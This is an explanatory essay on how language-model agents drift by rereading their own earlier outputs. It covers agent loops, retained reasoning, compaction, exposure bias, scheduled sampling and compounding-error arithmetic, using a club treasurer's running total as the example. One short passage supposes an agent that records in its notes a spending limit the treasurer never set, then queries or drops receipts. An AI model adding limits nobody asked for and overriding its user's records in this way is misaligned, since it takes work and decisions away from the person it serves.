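# How language-model agents drift by conditioning on their own outputs

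## How an agent's outputs become its inputs

A language-model agent is a program that gives a task to a large language model, then repeatedly carries out the actions the model specifies and returns the results, until the model indicates that it has finished. Coding assistants such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code work this way. Halfway through a long job, much of the model's input is text it generated earlier in the same job, and much of the rest is there because of that text. An early mistake, a habit of phrasing, or a slightly wrong idea of what the user wanted therefore stays in the input and can affect later work.

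### One token at a time

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To produce text, the software draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Call the text the model starts from $c$. The probability of an answer made of the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is then

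$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid c, x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Everything to the right of the bar is the prefix, the part of the sequence that precedes the token the model is predicting. The formula treats tokens that a user typed and tokens that the model generated in the same way. Chat systems label who wrote what, and training teaches models to use the labels, but the labels are also tokens in the prefix. Ordinary generation cannot erase earlier tokens. A model that has written a wrong digit can add a correction after it, but the wrong digit stays in the prefix.

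A model's output can become its input within a single reply, before any agent machinery is involved. Suppose the treasurer of a small club uses an agent to keep a running total of receipts, sending one receipt per message. The first three are for £40, £25 and £18, so the totals should be £40, £65 and £83, but after the third receipt the model writes £93. If the same reply goes on to work out how much remains of a £200 budget, it will probably give £107, because the wrong total is now in the prefix and the model computes from it.

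### The loop around the model

A language model on its own only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, makes it an agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the request and its result to the prompt, and queries the model again. The cycle can take hundreds of calls, and it stops when the model returns a message for the user without requesting another tool call.

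*Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) puts the update in one line. Leaving out the labels for who wrote what, it is

$$C_{t+1} = C_t \oplus a_t \oplus o_{t+1}$$

Here $C_t$ is the context, meaning all the text the model can read when it produces its next output. The agent's action is $a_t$, the observation that comes back is $o_{t+1}$, and $\oplus$ means "followed by". Everything below is about the middle term, $a_t$.

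A step is one unit of work, such as adding one receipt. A turn is one exchange with the model and may contain several steps. In Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, a whole chain of tool calls and results counts as a single turn until the model finishes its reply. The trajectory is the record of all the model's outputs, tool results and messages in one run, in order.

The model's weights do not change between calls, so anything it "remembers" about the job must come from the context. Codex resends the entire history with every request, so, as Bolin concedes, the total data sent grows with the square of the conversation's length. Caching reduces computation by letting the provider reuse earlier work, but only where the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. This is a strong reason to design the harness to append to the history and never edit it. For example, when a user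 changes working folders mid-conversation, Codex appends a message with the new location and leaves the old message in place.

Anthropic's newer models go further. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, if a developer's code alters an earlier message, the reasoning that follows it fails a check, and then the request can fail or the model has to answer without that reasoning. In the treasurer's case, a side effect of these rules is that writing a correction under the wrong total of 93 is easier than removing it from the history.

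### Where earlier output comes back

Apart from the answer in progress, the record of earlier turns is the most obvious way an agent's outputs become its inputs. OpenAI tells developers who manage a conversation themselves to include the model's previous output in the next request. A code sample in *Thinking Mode*, the Chinese developer DeepSeek's guide to its reasoning models, gives an example. A user asks for tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou. The model calls a tool for today's date, gets 19 April 2026, and requests the forecast for the 20th. When the user then asks about Guangzhou, the model repeats the date it already has and requests the forecast without calling the date tool again. Reusing the date is sensible and saves a call, but the model would have requested the wrong day's forecast if the user had asked the second question after midnight.

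Reasoning is a channel whose width depends on the product. A thinking model is one whose developers have trained it to write out extended reasoning before it answers, and this reasoning is often much longer than the answer itself. *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (2026) puts it at hundreds to thousands of tokens per turn, so that the history of a long session, where the system keeps it, holds more reasoning than answers. Whether the model sees the old reasoning again varies:

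- Anthropic keeps the reasoning from all earlier turns for Opus models from version 4.5 and Sonnet models from version 4.6. For older ones, and for its small Haiku models up to version 4.5, it strips out everything except the turn in progress.
- OpenAI leaves out reasoning from earlier turns by default in models released before GPT-5.6, and includes it by default in the GPT-5.6 family.
- DeepSeek drops a turn's reasoning if the model called no tool in that turn, and requires developers to send it back if the model did.
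- MiniMax, another Chinese developer, built its M2 models to carry their full reasoning forward from turn to turn, as *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) explains.

These developers are increasingly keeping models' earlier reasoning. Some older experiments tested thinking models that had no access to their own earlier reasoning, so the results may not hold for models that do.

In the treasurer's case, a system that strips reasoning would give the model only its reply, "the total is £93". A system that keeps reasoning would also include the line "65 plus 18 is 93". It is hard to predict which is worse, because the extra line repeats the mistake but also shows the faulty sum, which a careful reader could catch.

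Reasoning that was correct when written can later mislead an agent. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), which studies how agents keep track of a changing situation, points out that a retained note describes the situation at the time the model wrote it, so the note becomes wrong if the situation then changes. An agent that did no fresh reasoning responded little to such a change.

An agent's outputs can also return to it through files, which outlast the conversation. A coding agent's main output is often code that it saves to disk and later reopens. Many agents also keep notes. The conference organiser AI Engineer (2026), summarising a talk, describes a set-up for building large programs in which a first session creates a list of features, a progress file and a repository that stores each version of the code. Every later coding session begins by reading the progress file. The team wrote the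 feature list in a strict data format because its models were less likely to overwrite it than ordinary formatted text. Files can also make other channels redundant. In one test in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026), clearing the agent's reasoning once the relevant code was on disk did not change its score, though the agent then wrote about two and a half times as much new reasoning. In the treasurer example, a file that reads "total so far: 93" would still be there if someone started a new conversation.

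The last channel is compaction. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window, and a long run will exceed it. The usual remedy is to replace the history with a summary so that the run can continue. In Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, Claude itself writes the summary that replaces the older turns. Bolin reports that in an early version of Codex, the user typed a command to have the model summarise the conversation, and that summary became the new starting point. The harness may also warn the model to save material to its notes before compaction. Inspect, the model-testing software published by UK AISI (the British government's AI Security Institute), has a setting that does this.

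A summary of the treasurer's conversation might read "three receipts so far, total £93". If the total is wrong, a summary is the most worrying channel, because it keeps the total and may drop the three receipts needed to catch the error.

Outsiders cannot always inspect the outputs that return to a model as input. Developers who use Claude see at most a summary of its reasoning, while the model gets the full text back in encrypted form. OpenAI describes its compaction item as opaque and not meant for people to interpret. Someone who checks every line of the treasurer's visible conversation could therefore miss a wrong total that is still in the model's input.

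### One wrong total and what can follow

Two more receipts arrive, for £30 and £12. Here are three ways the record might continue.

| Turn | Receipt | True total | Error carried forward | Fresh error | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £18 | 83 | 93 | 93 | 93 |
| 4 | £30 | 113 | 123 | 123 | 123 |
| 5 | £12 | 125 | 135 | 145 | 125 |

In the fourth column, the agent makes no further mistakes. It adds correctly to a wrong starting figure, so the total stays exactly £10 too high. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) scores a very similar adding task, and its measure of step accuracy counts such an update as correct even when the previous total was wrong, although the task as a whole has failed. Any study of long tasks has to decide whether it is counting correct steps or completed tasks, and mixing up the two causes a good deal of confusion.

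A model's earlier output can cause a later error even if it was correct when written. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a real conversation. A user asked for code based on UMAP, a method for plotting complicated data in two dimensions, and three turns later asked for a different method, t-SNE, instead. With its old answer in the context, the model copied a distance measure from the first program into the second, where it was a bug. Without the old answer, it wrote correct code.

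In the fifth column, the agent adds 12 to 123 and gets 145, which is a new mistake. One possible cause is self-conditioning, in which earlier errors in the model's visible history make new errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned to continue text in the most likely way continues a record full of errors with more errors. Another possible cause is the length of the context, which has grown since turn 1. Models tend to do worse with long contexts even when everything in them is correct, and Anthropic gives declining response quality in long conversations as a reason to use compaction. The model may also just get one sum in fifty wrong, regardless of its context.

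The fifth column can't be used to identify the cause, because all of these causes leave the same record. Separating the effect of length from the effect of errors takes many runs and a comparison between histories of equal length that differ only in how many errors they contain, which is how Sinha and colleagues did it. If length is the problem, a shorter history should help even if it is full of mistakes. But correcting the current total may not be enough if the mistakes are the problem, because the wrong lines are still there for the model to read.

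In the final column, the agent notices its mistake. Perhaps it adds up all five receipts, gets 125, and tells the treasurer that its last two totals were too high. This is recovery, a return to correct behaviour after an error. Unless stated otherwise, the term means recovery without outside help. The same loop that spreads errors also makes recovery possible. When the agent rereads its context, it can correct the total only because the receipts are there along with the mistake.

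An agent can carry forward a mistaken purpose in the same way as a mistaken total. Suppose that after the budget remark in turn 3, the agent writes in its notes that its job is to keep the club's spending under £200, which the treasurer never asked for. An agent that reads those notes in a later session might start querying receipts or leaving some out.

### What comes in from outside

Unlike a model that writes one long essay, an agent also receives material it did not write. The observation term in the loop brings in command outputs, failed tests and complaints. In Bolin's example, the user replies that the new diagram is "missing the bike shed". Codex gives each item in the prompt a role that indicates its weight, and the model's earlier messages rank lowest, below the user's. If the treasurer writes that the third total should have been 83, the agent should believe the treasurer.

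Outside information can still depend on the agent's earlier mistake, though. If the agent's running total of 93 is wrong, it may ask a calculator for 93 + 30. The calculator adds correctly and returns 123, but the new total is also wrong, and it now seems more trustworthy because it came from a calculator. Asking the calculator to add up all the receipts from the start would have exposed the error. A test that the agent writes has the same weakness if its expected value is 93. To catch the mistake, the agent needs information that does not depend on it, such as the club's bank statement. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* advises developers to define what counts as done and how the model should verify its work, which is one way to set the check before the agent makes a mistake.

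Outside evidence can also leave the context before the agent's own words do. Anthropic offers developers tool-result clearing, which deletes old results that the agent could fetch again but keeps the record of the call. This frees a lot of space, but the agent may be left with its own remarks about a document it can no longer see, unless it opens the document again.

All of this happens within a single job, while the model's weights stay fixed. It is a different problem from training new models on machine-written data, where errors pass from one generation of models to the next.

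Anecdotes are easy to find for each effect that can follow a wrong total. It is harder to determine which effects remain after controlling for the others, how large they are, and whether they threaten an agent's ability to finish long tasks and keep to its user's goal.

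## Exposure bias and scheduled sampling

One explanation for these effects predates language-model agents. During training, a model predicts each token from a prefix of real text, but when it generates text, the prefix is what it has written so far. A bookkeeping model trained only on correct ledgers would therefore have no practice at continuing from a total of £93 when the receipts add up to £83.

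Exposure bias is the mismatch between training on prefixes from real data and running on prefixes the model generated itself. Every model trained only on real text has this mismatch, but how much harm it does depends a lot on the task.

### Where training and generation differ

Write $P$ for the distribution of real text and $Q$ for the distribution of text the model produces. Standard training adjusts the model's weights to maximise

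$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[\sum_{n}\log Q(x_n\mid x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})\Big]$$

This is the log-probability that the model gives to each real token after the real tokens before it, averaged over real sequences. Researchers call the method teacher forcing, because the real token goes into the prefix at every position, whatever the model would have chosen. Generation draws each token from

$$\hat{x}_n\sim Q(\,\cdot\mid \hat{x}_1,\dots,\hat{x}_{n-1})$$

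where the hats mark tokens the model wrote. The model is the same in both lines. Only the text to the right of the bar has changed.

To turn the mismatch into a number, let $s$ be a prefix and let $\ell(s)$ measure how far the model's probabilities for the next token are from the correct ones after $s$. Teacher forcing makes $\ell$ small on average over real prefixes. A user needs it to be small over the model's own prefixes. The difference is

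$$\text{EB}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim Q}[\ell(s)]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}[\ell(s)]$$

Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, apply this definition to a small "student" model that learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The teacher takes the place of $P$ and can supply the correct probabilities after any prefix, even one that no person would have written. With ordinary text, nobody knows what should follow such a prefix, which is one reason exposure bias is hard to measure.

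Teacher forcing is still used because it is fast and stable. All the real prefixes are available before training starts, so the hardware can process every position in a sequence at once. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes teacher forcing as still the most popular approach in both pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the later stage in which a model learns from example answers.

### Scheduled sampling

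The best-known early attempt to close the gap came from Google. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked with networks that take in a sequence one token at a time and carry forward a running internal state. They worried that one wrong token would push the network into a state it had never been in during training, where it would make further mistakes. Their remedy was to put some of the model's own tokens into the training prefixes. For training batch $i$, it works like this:

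1. Set $\epsilon_i$, the probability of keeping a real token.
2. At each position, have the model predict the next token from the prefix so far, and score the prediction against the real token.
3. Flip a coin. With probability $\epsilon_i$, add the real token to the prefix. Otherwise add a token drawn from the model's prediction.
4. Move to the next position, and update the weights once the batch is complete.

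The real token stays the target in step 2 even when the prefix differs from the real sentence. Suppose the real caption is "a dog chases a ball" and the model's token at the second position is "ball". The prefix is now "a ball", but the target for the next position is still "chases".

An untrained model produces noise, so $\epsilon_i$ starts high and falls during training. Bengio and colleagues give three ways to lower it:

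- Linear decay: $\epsilon_i=\max(\epsilon, k-ci)$, with a floor of $\epsilon$.
- Exponential decay: $\epsilon_i=k^i$, with $k<1$.
- Inverse sigmoid decay: $\epsilon_i=k/(k+e^{i/k})$, with $k\ge 1$.

Under the inverse sigmoid schedule, the share of real tokens stays near one for a long stretch and then drops. With $k=1{,}000$, for example, it reaches one half after about 6,900 batches.

They tested the method on captioning photographs, parsing (turning a sentence into a tree that shows its grammatical structure), and labelling short slices of recorded speech.

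| Training | Caption BLEU-4 | Parsing F1 | Speech error, real previous label | Speech error, own previous label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 28.8 | 86.54 | 15.0% | 46.0% |
| Scheduled sampling | 30.6 | 88.08 | 34.3% | 34.5% |
| Always the model's own tokens | 11.2 | often not valid trees | 34.6% | 35.8% |

BLEU-4 measures the overlap in short runs of words between a caption and human-written captions, and F1 measures how closely two trees match. Higher is better for both. The scheduled-sampling figures for speech come from the best of three schedules.

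The caption model won a well-known 2015 competition, which did a lot for the method's reputation, but on another caption measure, METEOR, the score rose only from 24.2 to 24.3. When the experimenters replaced real tokens with random words instead of the model's own, BLEU-4 still rose to 29.2, so some of the benefit came from adding noise of any kind. For parsing, there were only 40,000 training sentences, and Bengio and colleagues concede that they cannot tell whether scheduled sampling reduced the mismatch or just reduced overfitting.

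In the speech results, a model trained by teacher forcing made errors on 15% of slices when given the correct previous label and on 46% when it had to use its own, though the two figures come from different sets of recordings. The model that always trained on its own labels had almost no such gap. Bengio and colleagues suggest that it learned all it could from the audio and in effect ignored its earlier labels. Ignoring them does little harm in speech recognition, because the audio contains the answer. A captioning model that ignores its earlier words can't produce a sentence, which may be why the same training scored 11.2 on captions.

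### Why the objective is inconsistent

Later the same year Huszár (2015), in *How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model*, proved that scheduled sampling has this tendency built in. His proof uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

$$\text{KL}[P\,\|\,Q]=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence $\text{KL}[P\|Q]$ is zero when the true distribution $P$ and the model's distribution $Q$ are identical, and positive otherwise. Teacher forcing amounts to minimising this divergence, so it is statistically consistent, meaning that it recovers the true distribution given enough data and a flexible enough model.

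Now take sequences of two symbols, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and keep the real first symbol with a fixed probability $\epsilon$. Scheduled sampling then minimises

$$L=F+\epsilon R+(1-\epsilon)M$$

Here $F$ is the divergence between the real and the model's distribution of the first symbol. $R$ covers the cases where the first symbol $z$ is real, and $M$ those where the model wrote it:

$$R=\sum_z P(x_1=z)\;\text{KL}\big[P(x_2\mid z)\,\big\|\,Q(x_2\mid z)\big]$$

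$$M=\sum_z Q(x_1=z)\;\text{KL}\big[P(x_2)\,\big\|\,Q(x_2\mid z)\big]$$

$F$ and $R$ together are ordinary teacher forcing. The problem is in $M$, where the model receives a first symbol $z$ that it generated itself, but the target is the second symbol of a real sequence whose first symbol it never received. Since $z$ and the target are independent, the best prediction does not depend on $z$.

Suppose the data are AA half the time and BB half the time, and $\epsilon$ is one half. The model learns to start with A or B equally often. What should it write after an A?

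- In half of the training cases, the A is real, and the target is always A.
- In the other half, the model wrote the A. The hidden real sequence is as likely to be BB as AA, so the target is A half the time and B half the time.

Overall, the target is A in three quarters of cases, and a model that minimises this loss reproduces that frequency. It therefore writes AB or BA a quarter of the time, though neither occurs in the data. In general, the rate of mismatched pairs is $(1-\epsilon)/2$, where $\epsilon$ is the share of real prefixes, and more data does not reduce it. The rate is zero with only real prefixes and approaches one half as they vanish, at which point the second symbol is independent of the first.

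Huszár argues that, in the limit, the ideal network under scheduled sampling would use its memory only to count positions. It would be robust to its own mistakes because it would ignore the content of the prefix.

A later experiment fits the proof. In *Parallel Scheduled Sampling*, Duckworth, Neelakantan and colleagues (2019) trained a small transformer to write replies in task-oriented dialogues. Teacher forcing averaged 14.11 BLEU. Scheduled sampling scored 14.35 when a quarter of the tokens in the training prefixes were the model's own, 13.84 at half, 12.97 at three quarters and 3.95 when all of them were. Each scheduled-sampling score comes from a single run, so the small gain at one quarter means little, but the drop to 3.95 is large.

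Huszár's proof applies to training run to convergence on unlimited data, which nobody did in 2015. He speculates that the winning caption system stopped before that point and improved partly by coincidence. The fault lies in the training target, which belongs to a different sequence, and he does not show that training on a model's own prefixes is itself a mistake. Later on-policy methods avoid this mismatch by training the model on what should follow the prefix it actually wrote.

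The same trade-off still appears in *S$^2$LMR* (2026), which trains a system to find a chain of relevant passages in a long document, where each search depends on the passages already found. Training the system on its own noisy retrievals was meant to reduce exposure bias. On documents of the training length, this method came within 0.04 of teacher forcing on an exact-match score, but it deteriorated faster than teacher forcing as documents got longer.

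### Blaming the direction of the divergence

Huszár suggests that the training objective, $\text{KL}[P\|Q]$, rather than exposure bias, explains why the models of 2015 produced strange text. This objective becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to something that occurs in the data, but it only lightly penalizes giving probability to things that never occur. A model that can't fit the data exactly will therefore spread its probability too widely. Swapping the two distributions gives $\text{KL}[Q\|P]$, which heavily penalizes implausible output but only lightly penalizes leaving out part of what people write.

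The AA and BB data show how large the difference can be. A model too simple to make its second symbol depend on its first minimizes $\text{KL}[P\|Q]$ by producing AA, AB, BA and BB equally often, so half of its output is mismatched pairs that never occur in the data. It minimizes $\text{KL}[Q\|P]$ by always producing AA or always producing BB, which avoids mismatched pairs but misses half of the real data.

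Both objectives are consistent, so the choice between them matters only when the model doesn't match the data distribution exactly, which in practice is always the case. $\text{KL}[Q\|P]$ is hard to use directly because it requires the probability of the model's output under the real distribution, and researchers have only samples from that distribution. Huszár proposed approximating it with a form of adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to distinguish real samples from generated ones.

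Huszár accepts that models of the time recovered badly once they had written an unlikely prefix. If exposure bias is the main problem, replacing the model's own prefix with a real one should immediately make its output much better. If the model instead spreads its probability too widely, it will keep writing implausible text even after a real prefix.

### Switching the prefix

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) made that replacement in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* to find out whether exposure bias was a serious problem in the first place. By then researchers had proposed about a dozen alternatives to teacher forcing, and several comparisons had found that models trained with them wrote no better, or worse, than models trained with teacher forcing.

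They mainly tested a 16-layer Transformer-XL, an early transformer for long text, trained on about 50 million words of Wikipedia. They also tested a three-layer recurrent network of the kind Bengio and colleagues had used. Both are tiny by current standards, and neither was trained to follow instructions. Each model received a 20-token opening from a real article, followed by a prefix of 20 to 60 tokens that came either from the same article or from the model itself. The model then wrote 20 more tokens. They scored these continuations and divided the score after real prefixes by the score after the model's own. A ratio of 1 means the source of the prefix made no difference. If distortion builds up as a model writes, the ratio should rise with the length of the prefix.

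It did not. For the transformer, the BLEU ratio stayed between 0.998 and 1.003 at every length. Other measures of quality and variety gave ratios of at most 1.008. Prefixes of 80 and 100 tokens gave similar results.

BLEU doesn't measure whether a continuation fits its prefix, so the researchers built a stricter test of the next token alone. The test requires the correct probabilities, which real text doesn't provide, so they treated the 16-layer model as the source of truth, generated a training set from it, and trained a four-layer model on that set. On one measure of distance, the four-layer model's predictions were 1.011 to 1.027 times as far from the 16-layer model's after its own prefixes as after the 16-layer model's prefixes. Again, the ratio did not trend upward as prefixes got longer. Human ratings were consistent with this. At 60 tokens, raters scored the quality of continuations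 at 3.61 out of 5 after real prefixes and 3.59 after the model's own. The gap in how well continuations fitted their context was larger, about 3%, but it did not widen either.

The test can detect damaged prefixes. Shuffling the words of a real prefix raised the next-token ratio to almost 1.9, and replacing 30% of the tokens with random ones lowered BLEU by about 10%. The model's own prefixes had a much smaller effect.

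The model tended to return to normal even after scrambled prefixes. He et al. let it write for a while after the scrambled text before they began scoring, and the longer they waited, the smaller the loss. They call this self-recovery and suspect it stops errors from accumulating. The recovery was modest, though, because the model went back to writing plausible encyclopedia prose but the test didn't require it to notice or correct a wrong date.

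This is good evidence against the idea that the output of teacher-forced models inevitably deteriorates as they write. It is weaker evidence about agents, because the prefixes were at most about a hundred tokens long and a Wikipedia biography can continue in thousands of acceptable ways. He et al. also point out that a model that ignores context when picking words would easily pass their test. Huszár's position counter would pass too, so a small exposure bias is a good sign only in a model that uses its prefix.

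The results of Duckworth and colleagues suggest that better models gain less from correcting exposure bias. On a summarisation task, their faster version of scheduled sampling raised a smaller transformer's ROUGE-2 score (overlap in pairs of words) from 24.74 to 25.19. For a larger transformer with longer inputs, the score fell from 30.98 to 30.35. The original version of scheduled sampling is slow because it must generate tokens one by one during training. On the dialogue task, it ran at 0.13 training steps per second, compared with 47 for teacher forcing.

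### Exposure bias in current models

Teacher forcing is still the main way to pretrain language models, so the mismatch remains. Recent measurements suggest its effect depends on how exact the output must be.

Wang and colleagues divide the positions in a text into "bridges", where the next token must be exactly right, and "gardens", where many tokens would do. Swapping a plus for a minus in a derivation ruins what follows, but swapping "excellent" for "great" usually does nothing. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model (the student) to imitate a 7-billion-parameter one (the teacher). Some training used only the teacher's full probabilities, and some mixed in single tokens drawn from the teacher, which push the student to commit to one choice. The mixture matched the teacher less closely on the teacher's own text, yet it averaged 53.56 on four reasoning benchmarks, against 51.87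 for full probabilities alone. It scored higher because exposure bias fell by more than the fit worsened, which their measurements confirmed.

The effect that He and colleagues found may have been small because they tested encyclopedia prose, which can usually continue in many acceptable ways. An agent's work has many more places where few continuations are correct, such as file names, command options and running totals.

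Exposure bias seems to hurt performance more in audio than in text. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) found that a system for cleaning up noisy speech did considerably worse on every measure when it had to use its own earlier tokens instead of the true ones.

*Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) compares a student model with its teacher on 1,000 responses of more than 100 tokens, and finds that the gap in error between the student's own prefixes and real ones grows as the response gets longer. The paper adds up the error over all the tokens so far, so the gap would grow even if every token contributed the same small excess. He and colleagues measured the damage at a given point instead, so both findings can be true.

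A striking recent example comes from quantization, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits so that it can run on cheaper hardware. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, reduced Qwen3 models to fewer than three bits per weight, then trained them on fixed texts to match the originals. The retrained models kept 86% of the originals' performance on short questions that required no generated text. They kept 56% on school maths problems with answers of about 130 tokens, 27% on harder problems with answers of about 410 tokens, and 16% on competition problems with answers of about 3,200 tokens. Many of the long answers got stuck in repetition.

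Longer problems are also harder, and a longer answer leaves more room for mistakes even if the prefix has no effect. Chen and colleagues therefore took the same starting models and continued training them either on fixed texts or on text the models had generated themselves, with the same prompts and number of training steps. The models trained on their own text scored higher in all 16 comparisons, in one case by 45.6% to 23.2% on the harder maths set. This is strong evidence that the method as a whole works, but it does not isolate exposure bias, because the method also rewarded correct answers and reversed the direction of the KL divergence. The reversal is close to what Huszár recommended, so the result could support either his explanation or Bengio's.

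*An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports the closest thing to a modern prefix switch for models that are not damaged in this way. Four models continued solutions to altered versions of advanced maths problems, starting either from an expert's opening or from their own. They solved 162 of 409 cases with the expert's opening and 123 with their own, even though the expert's openings were shorter on average. That gap of nearly ten percentage points is far larger than any He and colleagues saw. The expert's opening contains the start of a correct proof plan, which must account for part of the gap.

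*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) provides newer evidence on recovery. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a maths solution, another model inserted an error (such as changing 1.5 to 15), and the original model continued from there. As the title indicates, models can correct such errors within the same answer. This is harder than returning to fluent prose because the answer must also be correct.

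### From tokens to turns

The same mismatch occurs at the level of whole conversation turns. A developer might train an agent on recorded sessions in which every earlier reply is good, but in use the earlier replies are the agent's own. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) extends exposure bias to dialogue and derives a bound on the resulting errors. Turns add a complication that tokens don't, because a different reply can also change what the user says next. If the treasurer's agent reports £93, the treasurer may ask why the budget is nearly half gone, a question that no recorded session with correct totals would contain.

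Few measurements exist at this level so far. *IMUG-Bench* (2026) tested models that handle both text and images over several turns. Scores on image questions fell clearly for almost all models over successive turns, while scores on text questions showed no consistent trend. The paper attributes the fall to exposure bias, with flaws in early images carrying over into later ones. It also notes that later images must stay consistent with earlier ones, which makes the task harder regardless of who made the earlier images. Scores could fall over turns under either explanation, so the decline alone is not enough to tell them apart.

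*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes a way to switch the prefix in conversations. The method takes finished conversations, keeps the user's messages, changes the assistant's earlier turns, and has the model generate its final answer again. A length-matched control guards against mistaking the effect of a shorter history for that of a better one. Because the user's messages stay fixed, the method does not measure harm that comes from users reacting to a bad reply.

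## Compounding error and the arithmetic of long tasks

Exposure bias concerns the quality of a single prediction. A long task needs many good predictions in a row, so even a low error rate can make it fail. Suppose the treasurer's agent gets one sum in fifty wrong, regardless of what is in its context. It gets the first two sums right with probability 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96%. By the 34th receipt, the chance that it has made no mistake is about one half.

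Compounding error means that failure increases with task length because errors at individual steps add up or lead to further errors. In this example, they only add up.

### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made this arithmetic famous in 2023 with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model generates each token from the ones before it.) According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, the slide gives the probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct as

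$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n$$

where $e$ is the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The argument has five premises:

1. Each token either keeps the answer inside the set of correct answers or takes it out.
2. The probability of leaving is the same at every token.
3. Errors at different tokens are independent, which the slide states openly.
4. An answer that has left the set never comes back.
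5. Training can reduce $e$ but cannot bring it to zero.

The first four give the formula, and the fifth makes a long enough answer almost certain to fail. In posts reproduced on the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun concludes that a solution would require models that are fluent without being autoregressive.

Critics mostly accept the algebra. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calls it fine but asks whether errors are independent and permanent in trained systems guided by a verifier. In a 2024 interview recounted by Sawtell-Rickson (2025) in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun conceded that independence is a strong assumption, and the interviewer, Lex Fridman, asked whether generation might correct itself. Another objection, raised in the discussion under the LessWrong forum post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive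 LLMs are doomed*, is that text can be unlike anything in the training data and still be coherent and true, so leaving the training distribution does not necessarily mean leaving the set of correct answers.

"Leaving the set" is also ambiguous. It could mean that no continuation can make the answer correct. An answer that leaves can then never come back, by definition, but a wrong digit does not take it out as long as the model can still write "correction: the total is 83", so $e$ is much smaller than the rate of wrong digits. Leaving could also mean writing any wrong token, which makes $e$ larger and easier to measure but allows the answer to come back. The argument is alarming only if $e$ is as large as in the second reading and leaving is permanent, as in the first.

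### One formula, two readings

For an agent, it is more natural to count steps than tokens. With accuracy $p$ at each step, the chance of completing $t$ steps without error is $p^t$. To find how long a task can be before success drops to some level $s$, set $p^t=s$ and take logarithms:

$$t\ln p=\ln s \quad\Rightarrow\quad H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

Sinha and colleagues call $H_s$ the horizon length. They derive it from LeCun's assumptions, which they adopt for this calculation only.

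| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 100 |

An agent with 99.9% accuracy per step fails half of all 693-step tasks, and anyone who needs 99% reliability can give it only ten steps. But raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, makes the agent's 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time) ten times as long. When the per-step error rate $e$ is small, this horizon is close to $0.69/e$, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Sinha and colleagues take the optimistic view that short benchmarks can make progress seem to be slowing while the length of task a model can complete grows exponentially.

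Both readings follow from the formula. It doesn't specify how fast $e$ will fall or the length of the tasks people want done, so it can't establish that these models are doomed.

### Allowing recovery

Now drop the premise that errors are permanent. Suppose that at each step an agent on the right track has a 1% chance of falling into error, and an agent in error has a 20% chance of recovering. Write $q=0.01$ and $r=0.2$, and let $x_t$ be the probability that the agent is in error after $t$ steps. Then

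$$x_{t+1}=(1-r)\,x_t+q\,(1-x_t)$$

The first term covers agents that were in error and stayed there, and the second covers agents that have just fallen into error. The probability settles where $x_{t+1}=x_t$, which gives

$$x=\frac{q}{q+r}=\frac{0.01}{0.21}\approx 4.8\%$$

In the long run, the agent spends about 5% of its steps in error. The error rate gets nine tenths of the way to that figure within ten steps and then levels off, however long the task is.

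The chance that a run has had no error after 300 steps is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. So roughly 95% of runs contain an error somewhere, but because runs can recover, roughly 95% are also on the right track at step 300. Without recovery, roughly 95% would be in error at that point.

The relevant figure depends on the job. If the treasurer looks only at the final total, it will be correct in about 95% of runs. If the agent pays a bill at every step based on its current total, almost every run will include a wrong payment, and correcting the total later does not reverse that payment.

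Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, add a third state for permanent failure. In their example, at each step a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. With a 25% chance of recovery at each contaminated step, about 60% do. The probabilities are invented for illustration, but the example suggests that better recovery can help as much as fewer mistakes.

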